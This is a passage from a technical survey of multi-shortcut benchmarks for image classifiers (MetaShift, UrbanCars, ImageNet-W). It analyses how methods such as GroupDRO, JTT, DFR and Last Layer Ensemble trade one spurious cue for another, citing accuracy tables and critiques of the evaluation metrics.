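*Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared 20 methods on 12 datasets, including a larger indoor–outdoor version. This version has 2,276 training, 349 validation and 874 test images, and its smallest training group has 196 images. The correlation is much weaker than in Waterbirds. Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association), is 0.41 for this version and 0.87 for Waterbirds. The largest group has 789 images, so the two aligned groups together make up at most 69% of the training set.

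Such a weak correlation leaves little room for mitigation methods to improve on ERM. Without group labels, ERM had a worst-group accuracy of 82.1%. The best method, which retrains the final layer with reweighted classes, reached 85.1%, and LfF fell to 72.3%. DFR scored 81.4%, slightly below ERM, although it raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 69.1% to 89.0% in the same comparison. With group labels, and with settings chosen by worst-group accuracy on the test set, GroupDRO reached 85.6% and ERM 82.6%.

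At the other extreme, *A²* (2026) uses a version in which every training cat is indoors and every training dog outdoors, and the test set reverses this. With features from DINOv2, a family of image models trained without labels, worst-group accuracy on whole images was 56.0% for the smallest model and 79.2% for one about 14 times as large. Cropping images to the region the model attends to, combined with DFR, raised the smallest model's worst-group accuracy from 54.5% to 67.7%.

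### One attribute or several?

Wu and colleagues write that MetaShift has "disjoint spurious attributes for each class" and present their result as evidence that DISC can handle combinations of attributes. Whether the shelf test contains several attributes depends on how one describes the photographs. "Contains a sofa" and "contains a bed" could be two attributes, each present or absent, and a photograph of a bedroom might have both. Alternatively, sofa, bed, bench and bike could be four values of one attribute, the context.

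The papers themselves treat context in these subsets as a single attribute. Wu and colleagues' dataset table has one spurious variable, with the values sofa, bed, bench, bike and shelf. Liu, Liu and colleagues similarly list ten contexts as values of one attribute. Yang and colleagues say their whole benchmark considers only a single attribute, which they list as a limitation.

There is also evidence that classifiers treat the contexts as variants of one cue. Liang and Zou measured how each step of training on one set changed the loss on others. They found a strong conflict between indoor cats and indoor dogs, whatever the particular object, which they attribute to the shared indoor setting. In DISC's analysis, the most suspicious concepts for cats were "wrinkle", "bed" and "curtain". When Wu and colleagues removed "sofa" and "bed" from the concept bank, "fireplace", "bedrooms" and "paisley"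 took their place, and worst-group accuracy fell by only 0.2 points. Accuracy should have fallen further if sofa and bed were separate shortcuts that each needed its own remedy.

UrbanCars can reveal whether a method trades one shortcut for another, because in some of its images the background conflicts with the label while the object beside the car is aligned with it. In the shelf test, no group shows a cat with a bench or a dog with a sofa, and every test image comes from the shelf set, so the score would not show whether a method had made a classifier rely less on beds and more on sofas.

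Wu and colleagues did observe something like a trade-off on other data, namely satellite images and photographs of skin lesions. When they chose the suspicious concepts before training and never updated them, the model's reliance on those concepts fell, but its reliance on others could rise. The skin lesion photographs have seven known spurious attributes, including rulers and ink marks.

### Is there a correlation at all?

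Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023), who introduced the *Spawrious* dataset of dog breeds, object that MetaShift does not create explicit spurious correlations between contexts and labels. They classify it only as a test of generalization to new settings.

This is true of the collection as a whole, a stock of labelled sets with no fixed task, but not of the subsets described here. In the training data of Wu and colleagues, every context occurs with only one animal, the strongest possible correlation. Liang and Zou directly set the share of conflicting images in their indoor–outdoor test.

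Part of the objection still applies to the shelf test. Lynch and colleagues require the correlation to be reversed at test time, so that a classifier relying on it gives the wrong answer. Shelves are a new context for both animals, so the test images are, strictly, neither aligned nor conflicting. A low score may therefore come from a shortcut, unfamiliar surroundings or the small training set of about 1,100 images. The reversed test in *A²* meets the requirement.

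### What real photographs add and what they cost

MetaShift uses real, unedited photos, so it doesn't have the artefacts of Waterbirds, where a classifier might use the edges or odd lighting of the pasted birds. Its photos of cats on beds also show the curtains, pillows and indoor light that usually accompany a bed. A method has to deal with all these cues together, as it would in practice.

The drawback is less control, starting with the labels. *SwordBench* (2026) left MetaShift out of its benchmark after a manual check of the cat and dog images found many errors, such as images labelled as a dog with a bike that lacked the dog or the bike. Tags can also be missing, so a photograph in the bench set may contain an unlabelled sofa. Liang and Zou argue that such noise makes the task more realistic, because few people would collect a dataset of dogs that were all indoors. That is reasonable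 for training images, but a wrong label in a test set causes a correct answer to be counted as an error.

The groups are also small. With 201 cats in the shelf test, an accuracy of about 62% has a standard error of roughly three points from the choice of test images alone. The validation set has 34 cats, so one image changes the accuracy on cats by about three points, which makes the set unreliable for choosing settings. The validation images also show the test context, and a developer facing an unknown shift would not have such images.

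Papers use the name "MetaShift" for different tests, with different data and networks. ERM's worst-group accuracy is 62.1% in *Discover and Cure*, 82.1% in *Change is Hard* and 56.2% in the hardest indoor–outdoor test of Liang and Zou.

Researchers could use the tags to build a test with two attributes, such as the setting and the presence of another object, but they would soon run out of images. If a second attribute were aligned in 95% of images and independent of the first, the smallest training group in *Change is Hard* would contain about ten photographs that conflict with both.

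## How UrbanCars is built and scored (2022)

Li and colleagues made each UrbanCars image by pasting an urban or country car and a second object onto a background. This let them choose how often each combination occurs and avoid the shortage of photographs that limits MetaShift.

### Three layers

The layers come from three existing collections: Places (photographs of scenes), Stanford Cars (photographs of 196 car models) and LVIS (photographs with outlined objects).

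| Layer | Urban version | Country version | Size and position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background (Places) | alley, crosswalk, downtown, gas station, outdoor garage, driveway | forest road, field road, desert road | whole image, 256 × 256 pixels |
| Car (Stanford Cars) | 128 models, mostly sedans, coupes, convertibles, hatchbacks and wagons | 68 models, mostly SUVs, pickups, vans and minivans | centre, in a square half as wide as the image |
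| Object (LVIS) | fire hydrant, stop sign, street sign, parking meter, traffic light | cow, horse, sheep | right, in a square a quarter as wide as the image |

To cut out the cars, Li and colleagues used MaskFormer, a network that outlines the objects in a picture. If it found several cars, they kept the outline that best matched the bounding box supplied with Stanford Cars. They then ran MaskFormer on the cut-outs and discarded any that contained a person. They also discarded backgrounds in which it detected people, cars or any of the co-occurring objects, because a "country" background might otherwise have contained a traffic light. For the co-occurring objects, they used the outlines in LVIS and dropped any in more than one piece, because these usually belong to partly hidden objects.

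Every image has three labels (car, background and object) and masks that mark the pixels of the car and the object. Li and colleagues released the code that generates the images rather than the images, because Places does not own the copyright in its photographs.

### The distribution

Let *y* be the class of the car, *b* the type of background and *c* the type of object, each either urban or country. In the training set,

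P(*b* = *y* | *y*) = P(*c* = *y* | *y*) = 0.95 and P(*b*, *c* | *y*) = P(*b* | *y*) P(*c* | *y*)

The second equation means the two attributes are independent within each class. They are still correlated in the training set as a whole, because both depend on the car. Background and object match in 90.5% of images.

UrbanCars has 4,000 training images per class, so it doesn't have the class imbalance of Waterbirds. In the validation and test sets, all eight combinations of car, background and object are equally common. Li and colleagues report 500 images in each of these sets, while Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, report 1,000. Since 500 images can't be split equally among eight groups, the first figure is probably per class.

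*Deep Attention Reweighting* (2026) calls UrbanCars a "many-to-one" setting because several cues are associated with one label. The term is unrelated to many-to-many correlation, in which a set of classes is associated with a set of backgrounds.

### In-distribution accuracy and the three gaps

Scoring starts with the accuracy in each group of the balanced test set. Li and colleagues weight these accuracies by the groups' training frequencies to get in-distribution accuracy, then subtract it from the accuracy on three sets of images:

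- **Background gap:** only the background conflicts with the label.
- **Object gap:** only the object conflicts.
- **Joint gap:** both conflict.

For ERM, they report an in-distribution accuracy of 97.6% and gaps of −15.3, −11.2 and −69.2 points, averaged over six training runs of a ResNet-50, a standard image network. Adding each gap to 97.6 gives the accuracy on the conflicting images, and the accuracy on fully aligned images follows from the weighted average:

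| Background | Object | Training images | Share | ERM accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| aligned | aligned | 7,220 | 90.25% | 99.2% | |
| conflicting | aligned | 380 | 4.75% | 82.3% | −15.3 |
| aligned | conflicting | 380 | 4.75% | 86.4% | −11.2 |
| conflicting | conflicting | 20 | 0.25% | 28.4% | −69.2 |

The unbiased accuracy is only 74.1%. The last row has so little weight that in-distribution accuracy would fall by less than 0.1 points if ERM got every image in it wrong.

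The joint gap is much larger than the sum of the other two (−26.5). The probabilities in the training set may explain this. An urban background multiplies the odds that the car is urban by 0.95/0.05, or 19, and so does an urban object. The combined odds are 361 to 1 when the two cues agree, but the cues cancel out when they disagree, leaving only the car as evidence. ERM is therefore still fairly accurate when one cue misleads. When both do, the evidence from the car has to outweigh two cues that were almost never wrong together in training, and ERM follows the cues in 71.6% of cases.

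### Why gaps, and what they miss

Li and colleagues object to worst-group accuracy because it considers only the images on which both attributes conflict. Take one classifier that follows only the background and another that follows only the object. Both have a worst-group accuracy of zero. Their gaps are very different:

| Classifier follows | In-distribution accuracy | Background gap | Object gap | Joint gap |
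|---|---|---|---|---|
| the background | 95% | −95 | +5 | −95 |
| the object | 95% | +5 | −95 | −95 |

If a method turned the first classifier into the second, worst-group accuracy would stay the same, but the gaps would show that one shortcut had replaced the other. A gap can also be positive, as here, when a classifier does better on those images than on average.

A small gap means little unless in-distribution accuracy is also high, because a classifier that guesses at random has an in-distribution accuracy of 50% and all three of its gaps are zero. In the paper's comparison, for example, SUBG has fairly small gaps but an in-distribution accuracy of only 71.1%. Each gap also pools urban and country cars, so it can hide a large error in one class that worst-group accuracy over all eight groups would reveal.

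If the test set has 1,000 images, each row of the ERM table is computed from 250 of them, and the three rows with a conflicting attribute have a standard error of two to three points. Repeating the training six times does not reduce this sampling error if the test images stay the same. The four-point difference between ERM's background and object gaps is therefore weak evidence that ERM relies more on the background than on the object.

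### The design choices

Li and colleagues call UrbanCars more photorealistic than the earlier digit-based datasets, and its cues occur in real street scenes, but the images are visibly pasted together. The object is always on the right, and a cow is always half as large as a car. Every car is scaled to fit the same square, so a tiny Smart and a heavy Ford pickup appear equally long, which removes one of the most obvious differences between the classes. The cut-outs also keep uncontrolled lighting and reflections from their original photographs.

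A car's label depends on its body type, not on where people drive it. Lamborghinis count as urban and Honda minivans as country. The Aston Martin V8 Vantage convertible is labeled country, which looks like a mistake because the coupe version and every other convertible are labeled urban.

Class names do not affect a network that learns the classes from labelled examples. They may matter for models that match images to text, which *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) tests on UrbanCars without training them on it. If such a model has to choose between "urban car" and "country car", using the background is a reasonable interpretation of the task. Spurious Vehicles, a later synthetic dataset from *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, avoids this ambiguity because its classes are sedan, minivan, SUV and pickup truck, and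 its four settings are urban, highway, rural and off-road.

Real photographs rarely show a traffic light on a forest road or a cow in an alley. In UrbanCars, 760 of the 8,000 training images have such a mismatch between background and object. Measuring reliance on each cue separately requires these mismatches. A drawback of varying the two cues independently is that only 20 training images have both a background and an object that conflict with the car's class.

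The background and the object are equally correlated with the car label, but a network learns the background cue faster. Li and colleagues compared ERM's predictions on the validation set with the background, object and car labels, where chance agreement is 50%. After one epoch, the predictions matched the background in 82.6% of images, the object in 60.6% and the car in 55.2%. After two epochs, they matched the background and the object in about 71% each and the car in 63.4%. One likely reason is that the background fills more than two thirds of the picture and the object at most a sixteenth.

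Li and colleagues trained for up to 300 epochs and kept the epoch with the best worst-group accuracy on a balanced validation set, using labels for both attributes. They did this even for methods that use no shortcut labels in training. Choosing the epoch with labels for only one attribute changed ERM's gaps by less than a point. But the validation set is also a source of unbiased data that a developer could train on. If it has 1,000 images, 250 of them conflict with both attributes, more than twelve times as many as in the training set. Li and colleagues kept the validation images out of training, even for DFR, which retrained its final layer on a balanced subset of the training images.

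### Changing one cue in one image

The gaps compare accuracy on different images, which also show different cars. Because UrbanCars images are built in layers, an experimenter can instead change one cue and leave every other pixel unchanged. Any change in the network's output must then come from that cue or from the edit itself.

Li and colleagues use the masks to create extra training images. They cut out the car and the object and fill the holes with copies of the surrounding background. They can then combine a car and an object from one class with a background from the other, or swap only the object. This requires no background or object labels, because a background taken from the other class conflicts with the car 95% of the time.

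Researchers can also remove one of the spurious attributes from UrbanCars. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) uses UrbanCars-B, in which the background is the only spurious attribute, as in Waterbirds.

Wang and Lu use the image layers to study how deep into a trained network a cue's influence can still be undone at the cue's location in the image. For each image, they make one copy with a background of the opposite type and another without the object. They have the background from before the object was added, so they can restore the hidden pixels exactly without a generative model. The 8,000 training images yield 16,000 pairs of an original and an edited copy. Wang and Lu keep the pairs in which the edit lowers the network's score for its original answer by at least 0.5.

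They run both images of a pair through the same network. At one layer, they take the features at the cue's location from the edited image, insert them into the computation for the original image and let the network finish. They repeat this separately at every layer and calculate

*W* = (*z* − *z*ₗ) / (*z* − *z*₀)

where *z* is the score for the original answer on the original image, *z*₀ is the score on the edited image and *z*ₗ is the score after the replacement at layer *l*. If *W* is 1, the replacement removes the cue's whole effect. If *W* is 0, it removes none of it, because the effect now reaches the output through features elsewhere. Wang and Lu call the cue "locked in" once *W* stays at or below 0.2 for three consecutive layers.

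On UrbanCars, this happened in 86.2% of pairs for a ResNet-50 and 89.4% for a vision transformer, typically about two thirds of the way through the network. When Wang and Lu enlarged the replaced region, lock-in came later but still occurred. For the transformer, *W* has to reach zero at the last layer because such networks normally take their answer from a separate summary vector, which Wang and Lu never replace. That does not explain why *W* falls so much earlier.

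Evidence Reset, a correction method, leaves the classifier unchanged. One small network chooses a layer for each image, and another reconstructs the features at that layer as they would have been without the cue. With a ResNet-50, worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars was 76.0%, compared with 72.5% when the correction used the same layer for all images and 45.8% for ERM. The background's influence was easier to remove than the object's. Evidence Reset needs a mask of the cue at test time. UrbanCars includes these masks, but ordinary photographs don't come with them.

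The comparison with ERM is less certain than the one with the fixed layer. The 76.0% is exactly the average of two scores, 77.1% for the background and 74.9% for the object, each calculated over four groups. Wang and Lu define worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars over eight groups. If ERM's score uses all eight, it is a stricter measure, because merging groups can raise the lowest accuracy but never lower it. ERM's average accuracy of 94.5% also cannot be a plain average over a balanced test set, because with one of eight equal groups at 45.8%, the average could not exceed 93.2%. It could be an average weighted by the groups' training frequencies.

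## What single-shortcut methods do on UrbanCars (2022–2026)

Li and colleagues ran 14 existing methods on UrbanCars, from general data augmentation to methods that use labels for both attributes. Eleven widened the background gap or the object gap relative to ERM in at least one setting. Three of those eleven widened it by less than a point, well within sampling error, but most of the other increases were large.

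### Methods that use no shortcut labels

Six of the methods neither use shortcut labels nor infer them, though the last of the six, CF+F, requires the car's location.

| Method | What it does in training | In-distribution accuracy | Background gap | Object gap | Joint gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | nothing extra | 97.6% | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| Mixup | blends pairs of images and their labels | 98.3% | −12.6 | −9.3 | −61.8 |
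| CutMix | pastes a rectangle from one image into another and mixes the labels by area | 96.6% | −45.0 | −4.8 | −86.5 |
| Cutout | erases a random patch | 97.8% | −15.8 | −10.4 | −71.4 |
| AugMix | mixes several distorted copies of an image | 98.2% | −10.3 | −12.1 | −70.2 |
| SD | penalizes large outputs | 97.3% | −15.0 | −3.6 | −36.1 |
| CF+F | greys out the car in some copies and replaces its surroundings with noise in others | 96.8% | −16.0 | +0.4 | −19.4 |

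CutMix triples the background gap. Its accuracy is 10.1% when both attributes conflict with the label, compared with 28.4% for ERM. A likely reason is that the background covers most of the picture, so the fraction of the image with an urban background roughly matches the fraction of "urban" in the mixed label. The pasted rectangle may also cut off part of the car.

Spectral decoupling (SD) does surprisingly well for a method that uses no information about shortcuts. It roughly halves the joint gap and lowers in-distribution accuracy by only 0.3 points, but it leaves the background gap unchanged.

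CF+F removes the object gap but not the background gap. Its noise covers the object and the background outside the car's bounding box, but some background remains visible inside the box, around the car. This may be enough for the network to learn the background cue.

### Labels for one attribute or for both

Developers often know about only one shortcut, so Li and colleagues ran GroupDRO, DI, SUBG and DFR with labels for the background only, the object only, or both. They used the same labels to choose the training epoch. The last column is the sum of in-distribution accuracy and the joint gap.

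| Labels | Method | In-distribution accuracy | Background gap | Object gap | Joint gap | Accuracy when both conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| background | GroupDRO | 96.0% | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 | 39.5% |
| background | DI | 94.7% | +2.2 | −27.0 | −25.2 | 69.5% |
| background | SUBG | 92.6% | +1.3 | −36.4 | −35.8 | 56.8% |
| background | DFR | 97.4% | −9.8 | −13.6 | −58.9 | 38.5% |
| object | GroupDRO | 95.7% | −31.4 | −0.5 | −54.9 | 40.8% |
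| object | DI | 94.2% | −36.1 | +2.8 | −35.8 | 58.4% |
| object | SUBG | 93.1% | −60.2 | +2.5 | −62.4 | 30.7% |
| object | DFR | 97.4% | −19.1 | −8.6 | −64.9 | 32.5% |
| both | GroupDRO | 91.6% | −10.9 | −3.6 | −16.4 | 75.2% |
| both | DI | 89.0% | −2.2 | −1.0 | +0.4 | 89.4% |
| both | SUBG | 71.1% | −4.7 | −0.3 | −6.3 | 64.8% |
| both | DFR | 89.7% | −10.7 | −6.9 | −45.2 | 44.5% |

With labels for one attribute, all four methods shrink that attribute's gap and widen the other. For example, GroupDRO with background labels cuts the background gap to −4.2 but widens the object gap to −26.9.

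SUBG with object labels is the most extreme case. It keeps 800 training images, 200 for each combination of car and object, and the background is still aligned in about 95% of them. The classifier is right on about 96% of test images when the background is aligned, whatever the object, but on only 31% to 33% when the background conflicts. It has stopped using the object and follows the background in most cases.

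A small gap does not always mean that a cue has stopped affecting predictions. GroupDRO with background labels has a background gap of only −4.2, but its accuracy falls about 30 points, from 69.1% when only the object conflicts to 39.5% when the background conflicts as well.

In the table, every method with labels for one attribute improved on ERM on images where both attributes conflict with the class. ERM scored about 29% on these images, and six of the eight runs with partial labels gained at least nine points. SUBG and DFR with object labels gained two and four points, which could be chance. Both cues mislead ERM on these images, so neutralizing one leaves only the other. Where only the unlabelled cue is misleading, the labelled cue supports the right answer, and the method removes that support.

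GroupDRO with background labels gained 10 points on images where both attributes conflict but lost 17 on images where only the object conflicts. Its accuracy averaged over the four combinations of aligned and conflicting attributes is 74.5%, almost the same as ERM's 74.6%. DI raised this average to 82.5%.

With labels for both attributes, all four methods have smaller gaps than ERM in all three conflicting groups. But in-distribution accuracy falls from 97.6% to about 90% for GroupDRO, DFR and DI, and to 71.1% for SUBG, which has only 80 images left to train on. Each gap is measured from this lower accuracy, so a method can have a smaller gap than ERM and still make more errors. When only the background conflicts, for example, GroupDRO scores 80.7%, DFR 79.0% and SUBG 66.4%, all below ERM's 82.3%. DI is the only method that beats ERM in all three conflicting groups, scoring 87% to 89% in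 each.

Kim and colleagues later added four methods that use both sets of labels. On images where both attributes conflict, upsampling (repeating images from small groups) scored 76.0%, upweighting (multiplying the loss on those images) 80.0%, and LISA, which blends selected pairs of images, 80.8%. Upsampling and upweighting thus did at least as well as GroupDRO. Kim and colleagues' own multi-objective method scored 87.6%, with an in-distribution accuracy of 91.8%. They call it the best on UrbanCars, but their comparison leaves out DI, which scored 89.4% on these images but had a lower in-distribution accuracy.

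### Guessed labels and the order of learning

LfF, JTT, EIIL and DebiAN work without shortcut labels. JTT and EIIL use guesses from a reference model, which Li and colleagues trained with ERM for either one or two epochs.

| Method | In-distribution accuracy | Background gap | Object gap | Joint gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LfF | 97.2% | −11.6 | −18.4 | −63.2 |
| JTT, 1 epoch | 95.9% | −8.1 | −13.3 | −40.1 |
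| EIIL, 1 epoch | 95.5% | −4.2 | −24.7 | −44.9 |
| JTT, 2 epochs | 94.6% | −23.3 | −5.3 | −52.1 |
| EIIL, 2 epochs | 95.5% | −21.5 | −6.8 | −49.6 |
| DebiAN | 98.0% | −14.9 | −10.5 | −69.0 |

One more epoch of ERM training reverses which gap JTT and EIIL widen. Li and colleagues attribute this to the order in which ERM learns the cues. After the first epoch, ERM mostly follows the background (82.6% of its predictions match it), so most of its mistakes are on images whose background conflicts with the label. JTT repeats these misclassified images 100 times. The object still matches the label in most of them, so the second model learns to use the object more.

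After the second epoch, ERM follows both cues about equally (roughly 71% each). Its mistakes include more images with a conflicting object, so JTT and EIIL correct the object shortcut better than before. Equal reliance should lead to a similar correction for both cues, but the background gap grew larger than ERM's. This may be because the background is easier to learn, so the second model relies on it again when the weights penalize both cues equally. Counting the training images that the reference model misclassified would help test this.

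Training the reference model for much longer doesn't help. With 40, 50 or 60 epochs, the values that JTT's inventors tried on Waterbirds, all of JTT's gaps are within 1.3 points of ERM's. By then, the reference model has probably fitted nearly all the training images, leaving JTT few misclassified ones to upweight.

LfF's biased network also relies more on the cue learned first, so LfF narrows the background gap and widens the object gap. Li and colleagues tried to fix this by adding a second biased network, which might have learned the second shortcut. The extended method had gaps of −15.6, −12.7 and −71.2, no better than ERM, and it lost LfF's small gain on the background.

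DebiAN is within a point of ERM on every gap. As on Multi-Color MNIST, a likely reason is that DebiAN can at most double an image's weight, while a correlation of 95% requires a 19-fold weight.

### Last Layer Ensemble

Li and colleagues' own method, Last Layer Ensemble, trains three final layers on shared features: one on the original images, one on images with swapped backgrounds and one on images with swapped objects. A small classifier estimates which of the three kinds a test image resembles and weights the layers accordingly. The gaps are only −2.1, −2.7 and −5.9, with an in-distribution accuracy of 96.7%. Training uses no shortcut labels, but the developer must specify in advance that the background and the object are the shortcuts, and the swaps require masks. Sarridis and colleagues object that such preprocessing can make the method infeasible on other datasets.

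The ensemble's own contribution is unclear because Li and colleagues' UrbanCars experiments do not include a network with a single final layer trained on the same swapped images. When they kept the features of an ERM model and trained only the final layers, the joint gap was −43.3, so most of the improvement depended on training the features too.

### New runs with a common training procedure

*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) rebuilt UrbanCars with the original generator and ran a similar set of methods three times each. It trained all the networks for 100 epochs with the same optimizer, without tuning for individual methods. The validation set has 125 images for each of the eight combinations of car, background and object, or 1,000 in total.

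| Method | Shortcut labels used | In-distribution accuracy | Background gap | Object gap | Joint gap | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | none | 98.5% | −8.3 | −10.1 | −61.4 | 20.0% |
| EIIL | none | 98.0% | −7.2 | −10.1 | −55.9 | 25.1% |
| JTT, 1 epoch | validation | 92.2% | −1.2 | −16.4 | −16.5 | 71.2% |
| GroupDRO | training and validation | 95.0% | −6.8 | −4.3 | −10.7 | 80.5% |
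| DFR | validation | 94.2% | −4.8 | −3.4 | −3.6 | 86.9% |
| ShortcutProbe | none | 94.3% | −3.1 | −3.3 | −2.9 | 88.5% |
| PEEL | none | 97.3% | −0.5 | −2.1 | +0.5 | 94.1% |

ERM's joint gap implies 37.1% accuracy where both attributes conflict with the class. The worst of the eight groups scores 20.0%, so the matching group in the other class must score about 54%.

JTT again narrows the background gap and widens the object gap. EIIL hardly differs from ERM here, although it showed one of the clearest trade-offs between the two gaps in the original experiments. This may be because Alavi used the last epoch of EIIL instead of using shortcut labels to choose one.

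Alavi also swapped the background or the object in test images and counted how often the prediction changed. For ERM, a new background changed 22.9% of predictions and a new object changed 18.0%. For JTT, the figures were 14.6% and 13.7%. JTT's predictions depended less on the object than ERM's, even though JTT's object gap was wider. This suggests that a wider gap doesn't always mean more reliance on that cue. The gap can also widen because the background no longer compensates for a misleading object, as a linear model in the same paper predicts.

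The swaps also show that JTT still used the background, despite its gap of −1.2. A gap compares average accuracies, so it misses changes that cancel out, with some predictions becoming wrong and others right.

### Why DFR improved so much

DFR's joint gap was −45.2 in the original experiments and −3.6 in the new ones. Its accuracy where both attributes conflict rose from 44.5% to 90.6%. ERM differed by only nine points between the two papers, so the general training procedure is unlikely to be the main reason for DFR's change.

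The two versions of DFR retrain the final layer on different data. Li and colleagues used only 80 images, ten from each group, all of which the network had already trained on. A ResNet-50's final layer takes 2,048 features as input, so it can fit 80 images in many ways, including some that still depend on the background. Alavi retrained the final layer on 20 balanced subsets of the validation set, each with up to 125 images per group that the network had not trained on, and averaged the results.

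Another of Alavi's results suggests that the ERM features were not the obstacle. The paper's method, PEEL, tests possible image edits, keeps those that strongly affect the model's output and trains on edited images. On UrbanCars, the candidate edits include exact swaps of the background and of the object. A version of PEEL that retrained only the final layer of the ERM model, using all 8,000 training images with both cues randomized, reached a worst-group accuracy of 89.1%.

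The full version reached 94.1% with one ordinary final layer, so a network trained on suitable edits may not need an ensemble. But these edits rely on UrbanCars' separate image layers. When an image generator made the edits instead, worst-group accuracy averaged 72.0% across three runs, ranging from 64.8% to 76.8%. In tests, only 28% to 43% of the generated edits that passed an automatic check had changed the type of background.

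### ShortcutProbe and the balanced validation set

*ShortcutProbe* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang) scored 88.5% on the worst group without shortcut labels, 1.6 points more than DFR scored with them. That difference is too small to rank the two methods, since each test group has only 125 images. ShortcutProbe starts from a trained ERM model and changes only its final layer. It looks for features that lead the model to give the same answer on images of different classes. For example, if the model classifies both an urban car and a country car as "urban", the shared feature might be the alley behind them.

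For each class, the method collects held-out images that the model assigns to that class, some correctly and some wrongly. It then learns a few directions in the space of features, the columns of a matrix *A*, and projects each image's features *v* onto the space that they span:

*s* = *A*(*A*ᵀ*A*)⁻¹*A*ᵀ*v*

Training chooses *A* so that the final layer gives the model's original answer from *s* alone, with a penalty that keeps *s* close to *v*. In the second step, the method retrains the final layer to minimize

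λ*L*ₒᵣᵢ / *L*ₛₚᵤ

where *L*ₒᵣᵢ is the loss on the full features, *L*ₛₚᵤ is the loss on the projections and λ is a constant. The ratio falls when the final layer classifies well from the full features and badly from the projections, so this step discourages it from using the features that the first step found.

Alavi ran both steps on half of the UrbanCars validation set and used the other half to choose settings by plain accuracy. ShortcutProbe received no group labels. However, the validation set is balanced so that background and object do not predict the label, so even ordinary retraining on these images would discourage the final layer from using either.

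Results on other datasets suggest that this helps a lot. On Waterbirds, whose validation set also balances the backgrounds within each class, Zheng and colleagues found that the method barely improved on ERM when the images came from the training set. With held-out images from half of the validation set, it reached a worst-group accuracy of 90.8%. But DFR reached 90.3% with the same half when given class labels instead of group labels, so the search for shortcuts added almost nothing to simple retraining on balanced data.

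Balance cannot be the whole explanation, because ShortcutProbe also works on CelebA, where hair colour and gender are about as correlated in the validation images as in the training images. Zheng and colleagues report 83.4% on CelebA, compared with 72.2% for DFR with class labels and 45.6% for ERM. On Spawrious, however, Alavi found no gain over ERM when the held-out images had the same correlations as the training set.

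The difference may be due to the number of validation images the ERM models misclassified. They misclassified hundreds in each CelebA class but fewer than ten per class on Spawrious, where the method therefore had little evidence of a shortcut. On UrbanCars, they misclassified about 220 of the 1,000 validation images, mainly because the set is balanced. If the set had the training correlations, it would contain two or three images that conflict with both attributes, and ERM would misclassify only about 15 images. Alavi's comparison doesn't test ShortcutProbe on such a set or plain retraining with class labels on the balanced set, so it can't separate the method's contribution from that of the data.

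## Several shortcuts in ordinary images, from ImageNet to vision-language tests (2022–2026)

ImageNet, a collection of web photographs in 1,000 classes, has long been the standard dataset for training and comparing image classifiers. Li and colleagues used it to check whether the trade-offs between shortcuts they had seen on UrbanCars also occur in ordinary photographs, where nobody has planted correlations. They report many, but most are small enough that a few test images or random variation between training runs could explain them.

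### The watermark on cartons

Many ImageNet training images in the class "carton" have a Chinese watermark across the middle that names a carton factory or a contact person there. None of the carton images in the validation set has one. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet recognises 48% of those validation cartons, compared with 76% of validation images overall.

To expose the shortcut, Li and colleagues created ImageNet-W, a copy of the validation set with the Chinese word for "shortcut" written three times in half-transparent white text over the middle of every image. The *watermark gap* is the accuracy a model loses over all classes when the text is added, and the *carton gap* is the accuracy it gains on cartons. ResNet-50 lost 26.7 points overall, falling from 76.1% to 49.4%, and gained 40 points on cartons. On average, the models in the main comparison lost 10.7 points overall and gained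 26.7 on cartons.

Larger networks and those trained on more data usually lost less. The four largest networks in that comparison lost only 3 to 5 points overall but still gained 8 to 30 points on cartons. Even CLIP, which was not trained on ImageNet's labels, gained 12 to 16 points. Li and colleagues found watermarked cartons in LAION, a web collection used to train some versions of CLIP, so the correlation is not unique to ImageNet.

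The carton gap is better evidence of a shortcut than the overall loss in accuracy. With the watermark, the average probability that ResNet-50 gave to "carton" rose by only 7.6 percentage points, so many of the errors behind the 26.7-point loss probably had little to do with cartons. The text also covers part of the object, which could cause errors by itself. Results with other texts support this. The English word "shortcut" lowered ResNet-50's overall accuracy by 6.4 points and six Chinese numerals lowered it by 6.1, but the carton gap was 8 points for the English word and 22 for the numerals. The wording in ImageNet-W was chosen partly because it caused the largest accuracy loss of the seven texts tried.

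### Measuring watermark, texture and background together

ImageNet has no labels for these cues, so Li and colleagues ran each network on several altered test sets. They used ImageNet-W for the watermark. They used two sets for texture: Stylized ImageNet, which repaints photographs in the style of paintings but keeps the shapes, and ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes. Each texture gap is the drop in accuracy from ordinary photographs of the same classes. They used ImageNet-9, which pastes objects onto new backgrounds, for the background. The background gap is the drop in accuracy when the new background comes from a random class instead of the object's own class.

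Unlike UrbanCars, this evaluation has no images in which two cues are known to mislead at once, so it doesn't measure a joint gap. The texture gaps also include the effect of anything else that makes a painting or sculpture hard to recognise.

In the main experiment, Li and colleagues kept the features of a ResNet-50 fixed and retrained only its final layer, with 12 existing or simple methods and with their own Last Layer Ensemble. Three of the 12 are augmentations that each target one cue. Watermark augmentation adds random Chinese, Japanese or Korean characters to training images, texture augmentation adds stylized copies, and background augmentation pastes objects onto backgrounds from other classes. These are the gaps in points, where smaller is better:

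| Method | Watermark | Carton | Stylized ImageNet | ImageNet-R | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 25.4 | 30 | 69.4 | 56.2 | 5.2 |
| Watermark augmentation | 5.8 | 14 | 69.3 | 56.2 | 5.3 |
| Texture augmentation | 25.9 | 36 | 64.0 | 53.2 | 5.7 |
| Background augmentation | 25.0 | 36 | 68.4 | 54.5 | 4.7 |
| EIIL | 33.5 | 24 | 66.0 | 61.4 | 6.4 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 6.2 | 10 | 61.0 | 54.9 | 3.8 |

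Each augmentation narrows the gap it targets, but texture and background augmentation also each raise the carton gap from 30 to 36 points. This may be because the watermark still predicts "carton" after another cue has become less useful. Stylizing a photograph changes its textures but preserves the watermark's lettering, and sometimes makes it easier to see. Replacing the background leaves the watermark in place because it lies over the carton.

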